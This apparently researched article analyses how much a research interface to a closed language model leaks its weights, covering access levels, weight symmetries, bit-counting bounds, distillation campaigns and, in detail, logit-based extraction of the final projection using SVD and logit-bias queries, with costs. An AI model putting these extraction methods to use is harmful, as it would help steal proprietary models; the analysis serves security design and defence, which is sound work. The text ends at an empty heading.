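# How much a research interface reveals about a language model's weights

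## Weights, research interfaces and what counts as a leak

A large language model is a program that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Its architecture is the sequence of operations it performs. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. The architecture and weights together define the model completely, so anyone who has both can run it on their own machines and retrain it, for instance to undo its safety training. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers see only the text the models generate.

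That leaves outside scientists with little to study. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model that gives out its internal states, and of none since the early GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the full list of next-token probabilities. A research interface is a proposed compromise. It runs experiments on a model for outsiders and sends back the results, but never the weights file. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, recommended such "research APIs" after reviewing 66 safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe one that already runs, but it hosts models whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't have to keep them secret. Evaluators such as Apollo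 Research (2026) now want comparable access to closed models.

The server computes every one of those results from the weights. In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane asked how deep an analysis a developer could permit before users learned enough to recreate the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues call withholding the file "neither necessary nor sufficient" for protecting the weights. They give the example of an interface that returns the product of a weight and the activation (the intermediate value) that the weight multiplies. A user who also knows the activation can divide the product by it to recover the weight.

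A narrow interface protects the weights only if users cannot reconstruct them by combining months of replies. If they can, the developer has given the model away, even if the weight file itself is secure. A developer who cannot estimate how much the interface leaks may also refuse harmless experiments.

### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The two sizes that matter most below are the vocabulary size *l*, the number of different tokens, and the hidden dimension *h*, the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 for the LLaMA models.

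The model first looks the token up in the embedding matrix, a table of weights with one row of *h* numbers per vocabulary entry. The token's row is the starting value of its residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its result. A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward. Before each block, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size and usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight.

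Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. It runs several heads side by side, and each head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. Following *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), one head computes

$$\text{head}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V W_O$$

Here *X* has one row per token and *d* is the length of a query vector. The product of queries and keys scores how relevant each token is to each other token, and a mask (left out of the formula) blocks later tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head uses those shares to average the value vectors, and the output matrix maps the average back to the residual stream, where the results of all heads add up.

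The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Its standard form, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes it, is

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

with a simple nonlinear function φ between two large matrices. One common φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A row of the first matrix and the matching column of the second make up one unit, or neuron. Llama-style models use a gated version, SwiGLU, with three matrices instead of two. These blocks hold a large share of a model's weights.

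The model normalizes the last layer's output once more, then multiplies it by the final projection, an *l* × *h* matrix *W*, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks the next token. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, where *h* = 8,192, the final projection has about 262 million entries, or 0.4 percent of the model's weights.

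### What an interface can return or accept

Policy papers usually divide access into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals) and white-box (everything). These levels are too coarse for estimating a leak, and papers define them differently. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) beyond grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes it in grey-box access. That paper's white-box level covers activations, gradients and custom training but does not list reading the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same levels but includes the weights in white-box access. A designer who agrees to "white-box access" therefore may or may not be agreeing to let researchers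 read the weights.

Considering each item separately is safer. The table lists the items by how much they appear to reveal, from least to most. A hook point, mentioned in the fourth and fifth rows, is a place in the model where the interface lets a user read or replace activations.

| Item | What the user receives or supplies | A research use |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The tokens the model picks | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
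| Log-probabilities | Logarithms of the probabilities of some tokens, usually the likeliest | Less noisy estimates of what a model can do (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Comparing "leaves" with "water" as stuffing for a camper's makeshift pillow, a test of physical sense (Michaelov and colleagues) |
| Activations, read | The vectors at a hook point | Checking whether they encode a user's politics, as part of a test for flattery (Casper and colleagues) |
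| Activations, written | The user replaces a vector and the model computes onward from it | Setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B so that it produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth" (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues) |
| Input gradients | How an output or loss changes with the input or an activation | Searching for inputs that make the model fail (Casper and colleagues) |
| Weight gradients | How a loss changes with each weight | Studying how training data shaped a behaviour (Michaelov and colleagues) |
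| Hosted fine-tuning | The user sends training data, and the retrained model stays on the server | Bringing out harmful abilities that prompts alone miss (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Returned adapter | A download of a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank update trained on top of frozen weights | Measuring which layers the training changed |
| Merged weights | A download of the original weights with the adapter's update added in | Repeating an experiment on a version that no provider can withdraw |

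The last row is the end point, since a user with merged weights has a complete working model. The order of the other rows is only a first guess, based partly on size. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats input gradients as a middle ground between outputs and weight gradients, because a model's inputs have far fewer dimensions than its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the general rule that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. Neither work specifies how close a given item brings anyone to that point, and size can mislead, because a small reply to a well-chosen question may reveal more than a large reply to a random one.

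Reading and writing are also separate permissions. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can switch off part of a model and learn something from the effect without ever seeing the original values. Similarly, the server can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, and report its accuracy without releasing the activations. But write access can amount to chosen-input access, in which the user picks the exact vector that enters a part of the model. Someone who types a prompt doesn't have this control, because the embedding table and all the earlier layers transform the prompt first.

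### The assumed attacker

The attacker in this threat model is a permitted user who sees only replies but may send any request the interface accepts, keep every answer and do any amount of computation on the answers afterwards. Carlini and colleagues assume the same kind of attacker for a commercial service, and they rule out clues from response times. A research user will often know more than a customer does, because reading from a hook point requires naming it. A request in NNsight, the software used with NDIF, names a module such as the down-projection in layer 16. It is therefore prudent to assume that the user knows the architecture and lacks only the values of the weights.

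Breaking into servers, bribing or being an employee, and measuring the hardware are real ways to get a model's weights, but they fall outside this threat model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a team that recovered a network from the power consumption of the chip running it. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access, including stolen credentials, which no reply format can prevent, and access that outlasts the evaluation. Two of the seven, model theft and capability reconstruction, concern copying the model, and only those two might be possible through replies alone.

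### Different weights, same function

Before asking whether a user has recovered the weights, one has to settle what recovery means, because many sets of weights compute exactly the same thing. Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

$$f(x) = 3\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x) + 5\cdot\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A ReLU network with one input, two hidden units and no biases has first-layer weights (2, −1) and second-layer weights (3, 5). An input of 1 gives 6, and an input of −2 gives 10. Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, changes the weights to (−1, 2) and (5, 3). Every entry is different, but the network computes the same sum in a different order, so no set of inputs and outputs can show which version the server holds. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls a change that leaves the output the same for every input a functional symmetry.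 ReLU also allows a unit's incoming weight to be doubled and its outgoing weight halved without changing any output. Applied to the first unit of the original network, this gives weights of (4, −1) and (1.5, 5).

Transformers have many symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the model's outputs the same. One can reorder the units of a feed-forward block or the heads of an attention block. Within a head, only the product of the value and output matrices matters, so multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse has no effect. The query and key matrices allow a similar change. Rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding token order, restricts that change, but according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) it still allows simple scaling. *ARO* (2026) describes a symmetry that spans the whole model. With the common normalization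 RMSNorm, one can rotate the entire residual stream, provided that every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match.

None of this protects a developer much. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent numbers, roughly 0.1 percent of the number of weights in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, which has that hidden dimension. A thief doesn't need those numbers anyway, because any choice of rotation gives a working model.

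The symmetries also depend on what the interface shows. Swapping the two units above doesn't change the model's output, but a hook point just after them would reveal the swap. For an input of 1, it would return (2, 0) before the swap and (0, 2) after it. Gradients can also help distinguish weights that produce the same output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that scaling a head's query weights up and its key weights down leaves the output unchanged but scales the two gradients in opposite directions. A richer interface therefore leaves fewer equivalent sets of weights.

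### Four outcomes that people call a leak

The mildest outcome is that someone learns a fact about the model's architecture. Carlini and colleagues worked out the hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo from its replies. They learned something about the model's size but did not recover any of its weights.

A user may also recover some weights. The same team extracted the final projection of two smaller OpenAI models, up to symmetries. How much this matters depends on which weights a user recovers and how many. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset would be unlikely to pose a significant security risk. That seems right for a layer that makes up a fraction of a percent of a large model, but less so if that layer helps a user recover the next one.

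Recovering all the weights up to symmetries is the outcome that amounts to read access, if it is practical for a user. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction, meaning that the copy and the original agree on every possible input. They don't treat recovering the exact original numbers as a serious goal, for the reasons the two-unit network shows. They achieved functional equivalence, but on two-layer networks with double-precision outputs.

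The remaining outcome is a functional copy, a separate model trained on the original's replies to behave like it. The copy's weights may have nothing in common with the original's. Jagielski and colleagues measure such copies in two ways. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the original's answer, mistakes included. If the original outputs 54 for 7 × 8, an accurate copy outputs 56 and a faithful one outputs 54. (Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" more strictly, for agreement on all inputs.) Plain text is enough to train a functional copy, so any company that sells access to a model's text replies already runs this risk. A research interface may make copying easier, but withholding activations and gradients will not prevent it.

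Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judged full recovery of the weights impractical for models with billions of them, but the attacker they define sees only prompts and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues proved that certain two-layer networks take an exponential number of queries to extract, even when every reply contains the logits. If each input feature can take *p* values, a network of width 3*k* can output zero on all but a *p*⁻ᵏ fraction of inputs, and in the worst case the attacker needs about *p*ᵏ queries to find the rest. With 256 values per feature and *k* = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries. However, the proof does not show that trained models resemble this worst case. It also assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, which is no longer true once an interface returns activations.

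Carlini and colleagues give more practical reasons why the older full-recovery attacks fail on commercial language models. The models are far larger, use nonlinear functions other than ReLU and contain parts, such as attention and normalization, that those attacks cannot handle. They also accept only tokens, so an attacker cannot change an input very slightly and measure the effect on the output, and they return outputs with limited precision. The last two obstacles come from the commercial interface, and a research interface that accepts arbitrary activations and returns full-precision vectors would remove both.

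## Counting how much an interface can reveal

The first check a reviewer can make is simple arithmetic. The weights have a known size in bits, and one reply can carry only so many bits. Dividing the size of the weights by the capacity of a reply gives the smallest number of replies that could contain all of them:

$$N \geq \frac{P \times b_w}{b_r}$$

Here *P* is the number of weights, *b_w* is the number of bits per weight, and *b_r* is the most bits one reply can carry.

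A model with a single 16-bit weight and an interface that answers only yes or no illustrates why this is a minimum. The weight has 65,536 possible values, but fifteen answers have only 32,768 possible combinations. Whatever questions the user picks, some values must produce the same fifteen answers, and a user who knew nothing about the weight beforehand can't tell those values apart. That user needs at least sixteen answers to be certain of the weight.

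### A model with 70 billion weights

The example model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, a total of 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. It has 80 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In the table, each returned number counts as 16 bits, the same as a weight. A position is one token's place in a text.

| What the interface returns | Most it can carry | Minimum for all the weights |
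|---|---|---|
| Text | About 17 bits a token | 66 billion tokens |
| Full logits, once the user knows the final projection | 8,192 numbers a position | 8.5 million positions |
| Residual stream after every layer | 655,360 numbers a position | 107,000 positions |
| Full weight gradient | 70 billion numbers | 1 gradient |

The figure for text comes from the vocabulary size. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most log₂(128,000) bits, or about 17. That is about as many bits as a weight takes up, so revealing all the weights would take at least roughly one token per weight. Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, estimates that a lab's best model may generate, for all its users combined, about as many tokens as it has weights, though reasoning models and agents have probably raised the total since.

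Real text also carries much less than 17 bits per token, because most of it is predictable. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) treats 17 bits as an upper bound and cites work that used language models to compress Wikipedia to about a tenth of its size. At four characters per token, that is about 3 bits per token, which would raise the minimum to about 350 billion tokens.

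The server returns 128,000 logits for each position but computes them all from one vector of 8,192 numbers, so the other 119,808 are redundant. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a user can reduce a full list of next-token probabilities to as many numbers as the hidden dimension without losing information.

The residual stream gives 80 such vectors at every position, so the minimum is 107,000 positions, about the length of a novel. A single experiment on a modest dataset could exceed that.

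### Enough bits are not a solution

A user who has collected enough bits still has to work out the weights from them, which is sometimes easy. Carlini and colleagues applied the same counting method to an interface that returned only the chosen token but let users adjust tokens' scores. They calculated that any attacker would need at least 1.53 queries per logit to recover the logits to 6 bits of precision, and at least 3.57 for 23 bits. Their best attack needed only about one query per logit more than the minimum.

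But the model computes logits last, and most of its weights act much earlier in the computation. In the example, 8.5 million positions of logits give about 70 billion nonlinear equations in 70 billion unknowns, and nobody has shown how to solve such a system. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Extraction meets Distillation* that the number of bits in a reply limits what the reply can carry but does not limit recovery of the weights. It limits recovery only if, as assumed above, the user starts with no knowledge and wants the exact numbers.

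Their experiments also show how hard deep layers can be to recover. The attack had access to gradients, hidden activations and even some of the true weights. On their largest synthetic network, it still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ReLU. With Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them, it recovered 51 to 57. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that current theory can't quantify the fundamental limits of extraction under different constraints.

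How much a reply reveals depends on where in the model it comes from as well as on its size. The residual stream after every layer shows each layer's input and output, so a user may be able to solve for the matrices one layer at a time, which turns one problem with 70 billion unknowns into 80 smaller ones. By the count alone, the residual stream is 80 times as revealing as logits, but the difference in how hard it is to recover the weights is probably much larger.

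The count is closest to the amount of data actually needed when an intruder controls the server, because the intruder can send out the weights themselves instead of having to solve for them. Redwood Research proposed capping a data center's total uploads with this case in mind. A permitted user who receives less data than the floor cannot recover the weights exactly from scratch, but one who receives more may or may not be able to.

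### What moves the real figure

Replies repeat some of the same information, so a user needs more of them. Each residual vector is the previous one plus what the layer added, and similar prompts produce similar vectors. Weight gradients are an extreme case. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the matrix's input and an error signal passed back from the output. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, the server therefore computes all 67 million numbers in the gradient from just 16,384. Those 67 million numbers can't all vary independently unless the prompt has at least 8,192 tokens, so one gradient from a short prompt is far from enough, despite the last row of the table.

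The count depends on numerical precision. Returning 8-bit numbers would double the minimum number of positions for logits or the residual stream. Returning 32-bit numbers would halve it in theory, but the extra digits may be of little use if the server computes in 16 bits.

A user also cannot learn about weights that took no part in the computation. A row of the embedding matrix is used only when its token appears in the input. A text of 107,000 positions contains at most 107,000 different tokens, so at least 21,000 rows, with about 172 million weights, would not affect the replies. The floor for the residual stream therefore cannot be reached in this example. The same problem arises with a ReLU unit that stays at zero on every input the user tries. This may not matter to someone who only wants a working model, since weights that ordinary text never uses don't affect the model's output on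 such text.

The symmetries described earlier lower the figure only slightly, because a rotation of the residual stream accounts for about 34 million of the 70 billion numbers. Compression lowers it far more. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed the small model Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits a weight and retrained it on up to a billion tokens. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 56.5 for the original. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6, about what guessing would give, so the compressed weights had kept most of the model's knowledge. Qwen2-7B was retrained much less and lost more, falling from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits a weight.

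At 1.15 bits a weight, the 70-billion-weight model would take up 80.5 billion bits, and the minimum amount of text needed would drop from 66 billion tokens to under 5 billion. The lower minimum is for only a good approximation of the weights. Compression also doesn't make the attack any easier, because it requires having the weights, and Brown and colleagues were studying intruders who are already on the server.

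Prior knowledge can lower the figure most of all. If the developer built the secret model by fine-tuning a public one, the user lacks only the difference between them, which may be small, especially if the developer trained a LoRA adapter. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a known base model helps when an interface returns scores for only the 20 most likely tokens. They calculated how far apart two complete next-token distributions could be, on a scale from 0 to 1, while both still fitted the reply. For a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, the average was 0.91. It fell to 0.49 for a user who knew the base model and could assume that fine-tuning had raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1. With a limit of 5 instead, the average was 0.75, but the team's own fine-tuning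 exceeded even that limit at 21 percent of positions.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how few bits a user might need when the prior is another capable model. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked ten yes-or-no questions about its solution and revised it using answers from the larger Claude Opus. Among problems that only the larger models had solved, Haiku then got 23 to 72 percent right on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. However, Haiku did nearly as well on most benchmarks when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from rechecking its solution, and Opus's ten bits added only a few points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Haiku got 19 percent right with its own answers and 23 percent with Opus's.

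### Copying the behaviour from text

The count doesn't apply to someone who only wants a functional copy. The usual way to make one is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. The student usually starts as a capable pretrained model, so the answers only have to supply what it lacks.

Nie and colleagues copied most of a fine-tuned skill with far less text than the floor for exact recovery of the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, which raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 percent, and treated that gain as the secret. A student that started from the same base model and trained on 2,000 of the teacher's worked answers reached 43.0 percent, recovering 96 percent of the gain. Even at 512 tokens an answer, the training text comes to about a million tokens, while the floor for exactly recovering the teacher's weights from text is about 560 million. The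 test favoured the copier because the skill was narrow and the two models shared a starting point. Nie and colleagues call the setting close to an upper bound.

A reconstructed model can agree closely with the original even when some of the recovered weights are wrong. On the two smallest synthetic networks in Biswas and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructed models gave the same label as the original on 98.9 to 99.9 percent of 5,000 fresh inputs. When the team stopped using the true weights to work out the signs of the recovered neurons, the signs became less accurate but agreement stayed high.

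Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024.

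The reports don't give the length of an exchange, so it is hard to compare these totals with the floor. For the example model of 70 billion weights, 16 million exchanges would have to average about 4,100 tokens of reply to reach the floor of 66 billion tokens. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a later disclosure, gives 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba campaign, which would need only about 440 tokens each. That campaign may well have passed the text floor for a model of this size, but it is accused of copying capabilities, not recovering weights.

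These reports come from the companies that lost the data and from their government. They are better evidence of how much the distillers collected than of how much the copies improved, though the agencies assert that distillation made the Chinese labs' development much faster and cheaper.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. But a 99 percent cut to 16 million exchanges would still leave 160,000, and 2,000 answers were enough to copy one narrow skill in the Qwen3 experiment.

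### What logits and hidden states add to copying

Since any text service already carries this risk, a designer needs to know how much worse a research interface makes it. Text shows the student which token the teacher picked. Logits also show what probability the teacher gave every other token, which is why *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) calls them a richer signal. The student then trains to minimize

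$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} T_i(v)\,\log\frac{T_i(v)}{S_i(v)}$$

where *n* is the length of the text, and *T_i(v)* and *S_i(v)* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v* at position *i*. The inner sum, called the KL divergence, measures the gap between the two distributions and is zero when they are the same.

The benefit of seeing a teacher's logits depends on how the teacher spreads its probability. In *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026), the teacher, an 8-billion-weight model for recognizing emotions, put an average of 0.98 of its probability on one token, so matching its whole distribution was almost the same as copying its chosen token. A teacher that writes open-ended text would probably be less certain, which would make its logits more useful.

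Nie and colleagues directly compared logits with text. The table gives the share of the teacher's secret gain that each student acquired, in maths and in a similar test on code. The restricted interface reveals only the K most likely tokens.

| What the student learned from | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of the K likeliest tokens | 12% | 46% |
| Full logits | 56% | 44% |
| Answers the teacher wrote | 96% | 100% |

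Training on the teacher's text gave the best results on both tasks, but the comparison is slightly biased against logits. The students in the first two rows saw the teacher's logits only on existing text, while those in the last row saw the teacher's complete answers. A user with access to logits can also get complete answers by choosing one token at a time and adding it to the prompt. Adding logits to the written maths answers raised the share from 96 to 103 percent, but this gain is small given the variation between runs, and that student had also trained on extra text.

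The choice of prompts also mattered a lot. Full logits on general Wikipedia text transferred only 15 percent of the maths gain, even though the student had closed 97 percent of the KL gap on that kind of text.

For maths, then, the worked solution seems to be the valuable part, so a research interface that returned a model's hidden reasoning text could help a copier more than one that returned logits. Distillers already try to get that text. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who obtained protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

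There is less evidence on hidden states. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and trained students of 9, 18 and 24 layers. Students that matched the teacher's hidden states as well as its logits did 2 to 3 percent better than students that matched only the logits. Both kinds beat students trained without a teacher by 4 to 9 percent. But the experimenters had built each student from the teacher's layers, so its vectors had the same length as the teacher's and started out with much the same meaning. An outsider, who doesn't have those layers, would usually train a student with a different hidden dimension. That student would first have to learn how its vectors correspond to the teacher's, so the gain could well be smaller.

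## Interfaces that return logits or accept token biases

A user can train an imitation of a model on its logits, or calculate some of the model's actual weights from them without any training. Carlini and colleagues used the second approach in 2024 to recover the final projection, *W*, of two OpenAI models.

### Calculating the final projection

For a prompt *p*, the model computes the logits

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

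where *g(p)* is the normalized vector of length *h* that leaves the last layer. The user sees *z(p)* but knows neither *W* nor *g(p)*. After *n* prompts, the user can set the replies side by side as the columns of a matrix:

$$Q = [\,z(p_1)\;\; z(p_2)\;\cdots\; z(p_n)\,] = W H$$

The columns of *H* are the hidden vectors. Because *W* has only *h* columns, the rank of *Q* (the number of linearly independent columns it has) can't exceed *h*. Once the user has *h* linearly independent replies, every further reply is a weighted sum of those.

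Take a model with four tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden dimension of 2, and suppose that three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1):

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The third column of *Q* equals the second minus the first, so *Q* has rank 2, and the user has learned that the hidden dimension is 2. The first two columns of *Q* equal *W* times a 2 × 2 matrix *G*, whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The user doesn't know *G*, but it is the same for every row, so the user would need only its four entries to recover *W*.

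In a real model, rounding errors keep any reply from being an exact sum of others, so the user computes the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much the replies vary along each of several perpendicular directions. For the small example they are 8.95, 3.99 and 0. In a real model the zeros become tiny numbers, and the hidden dimension is the number of values before the sudden drop. The same calculation, the singular value decomposition, writes *Q* as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The first *h* columns of *U*Σ are *W* times some *h* × *h* matrix, as in the example.

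Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models with public weights. In five of them, the estimated hidden dimension was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model barely uses the other 11 directions, which vanish at low numerical precision. To check the weights, they chose the *G* that fitted best and compared the result with the real matrix. The typical error for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA was 0.00005, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

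The example model has a hidden dimension of 8,192, and its final projection holds about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5 percent of the total. An interface that returned full logits at every position would reveal this matrix, up to *G*, in slightly more than 8,192 positions, about the length of a long magazine article. The replies would take up about 2.1 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of the matrix. For this layer, the minimum found by counting bits is therefore close to the amount of data a user needs.

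Returning logits for only some tokens gives limited protection. Logits for 10,000 fixed tokens would reveal the hidden dimension and the 10,000 matching rows of *W*. With 8,192 fixed tokens or fewer, the replies would never become redundant, so the calculation would reveal nothing. This would hold only if users could not change which tokens they see.

### Rebuilding logits that the interface hides

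Commercial services did not return full logits in 2024. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users set a logit bias between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens. The server added this bias to a token's logit before picking the next token. Carlini and colleagues showed that these two options together were enough to rebuild the full list of logits.

The trick is to push an unlikely token into the top five and compare it with a reference token *R*, normally the likeliest one. If the user adds a bias *B* to token *i* and the reply gives log-probabilities *y_i* and *y_R*, then

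$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit to produce the log-probabilities, so that amount cancels when the log-probability of the reference token *R* is subtracted from that of token *i*. Suppose *R* has a logit of 10 and token *i* has a logit of 2. A bias of 20 raises token *i* to 22, so its log-probability in the reply is 12 above *R*'s. Subtracting the bias gives −8, the true difference between the logits. Each reply can include *R* and four other tokens, so a user learns four logits relative to *R* per query and can cover the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

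Carlini and colleagues then tested much tighter restrictions on the interface. One version returned only the top token's log-probability and allowed no bias except −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 frees a little probability, some of which goes to the top token. The size of the top token's rise reveals how likely the lowered token was.

In another version the interface returned no probabilities at all, only the highest-scoring token. A user can still find the gap between two tokens by trial. If the leader is at most 16 ahead, the user gives the other token a bias of 8 and sees which one wins, then tries 4 or 12, and so on. This takes about ten queries per logit for 7 bits of precision. A better method biases many tokens at once, with the biases chosen so that each has a similar chance of winning. If token *k* wins, then

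$$z_k + b_k \geq z_j + b_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

so one answer narrows the possible range of many logits. Carlini and colleagues reached 18 bits of precision at 3.7 queries per logit this way.

The table's last column multiplies their rates by the 1.05 billion logits a user would need for the example model's final projection.

| What the interface offers | Precision of the logits | Queries per logit | Needed for the example model |
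|---|---|---|---|
| Full logits | As returned | None beyond the prompt | About 8,200 positions |
| Top-5 log-probabilities and logit bias | 23.0 bits | 0.25 | 262 million queries |
| Top log-probability and a bias of −1 or 0 | 6.1 bits | 1.0 | 1.05 billion queries |
| The chosen token and logit bias | 18.0 bits | 3.7 | 3.9 billion queries |

Compared with the old commercial interface, hiding the log-probabilities makes the attack about 15 times as long, while returning full logits shortens it by a factor of about 32,000. A research interface that returns full logits is therefore much easier to attack than the services these attacks were built for, and its designer should treat the final projection as public.

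### What the attack cost on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models and afterwards confirmed that every hidden dimension they found was correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
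| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After fitting *G*, the typical error in the recovered weights was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. The replies can also be used to tell which normalization method these two models use, because LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's entries. This removes one dimension, and the singular values show that it is missing.

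The team did not extract the projections of the other three models, to keep the weights secure, so the costs of extracting them are estimates. At OpenAI's request, it did not publish the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models, and it deleted the data from the attack.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and did publish a number, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty replies can only raise the estimate. About 500 faulty replies would explain the gap, which is plausible, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the number.

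They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models with that hidden dimension are about that size. This step is weaker, and they note that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

Logits can also reveal a model's update history. Every possible logit vector lies in the *h*-dimensional space spanned by the columns of the final projection matrix *W*, and a user who has mapped that space can check whether it changes. If the logits change but the space does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes, *W* has changed too. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on training checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small open model. An output fitted the space of the checkpoint that produced it, but not the spaces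 of the checkpoints just before and after. The researchers see this as a benefit because customers could detect when a provider swaps models without telling them.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. This change blocks the comparison with a reference token but not the methods that need only the chosen token. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and about $16,000 with one of the slower methods that use only the chosen token. Google also changed its interface, but Carlini and colleagues don't describe how.

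### From an unknown matrix to a rotation

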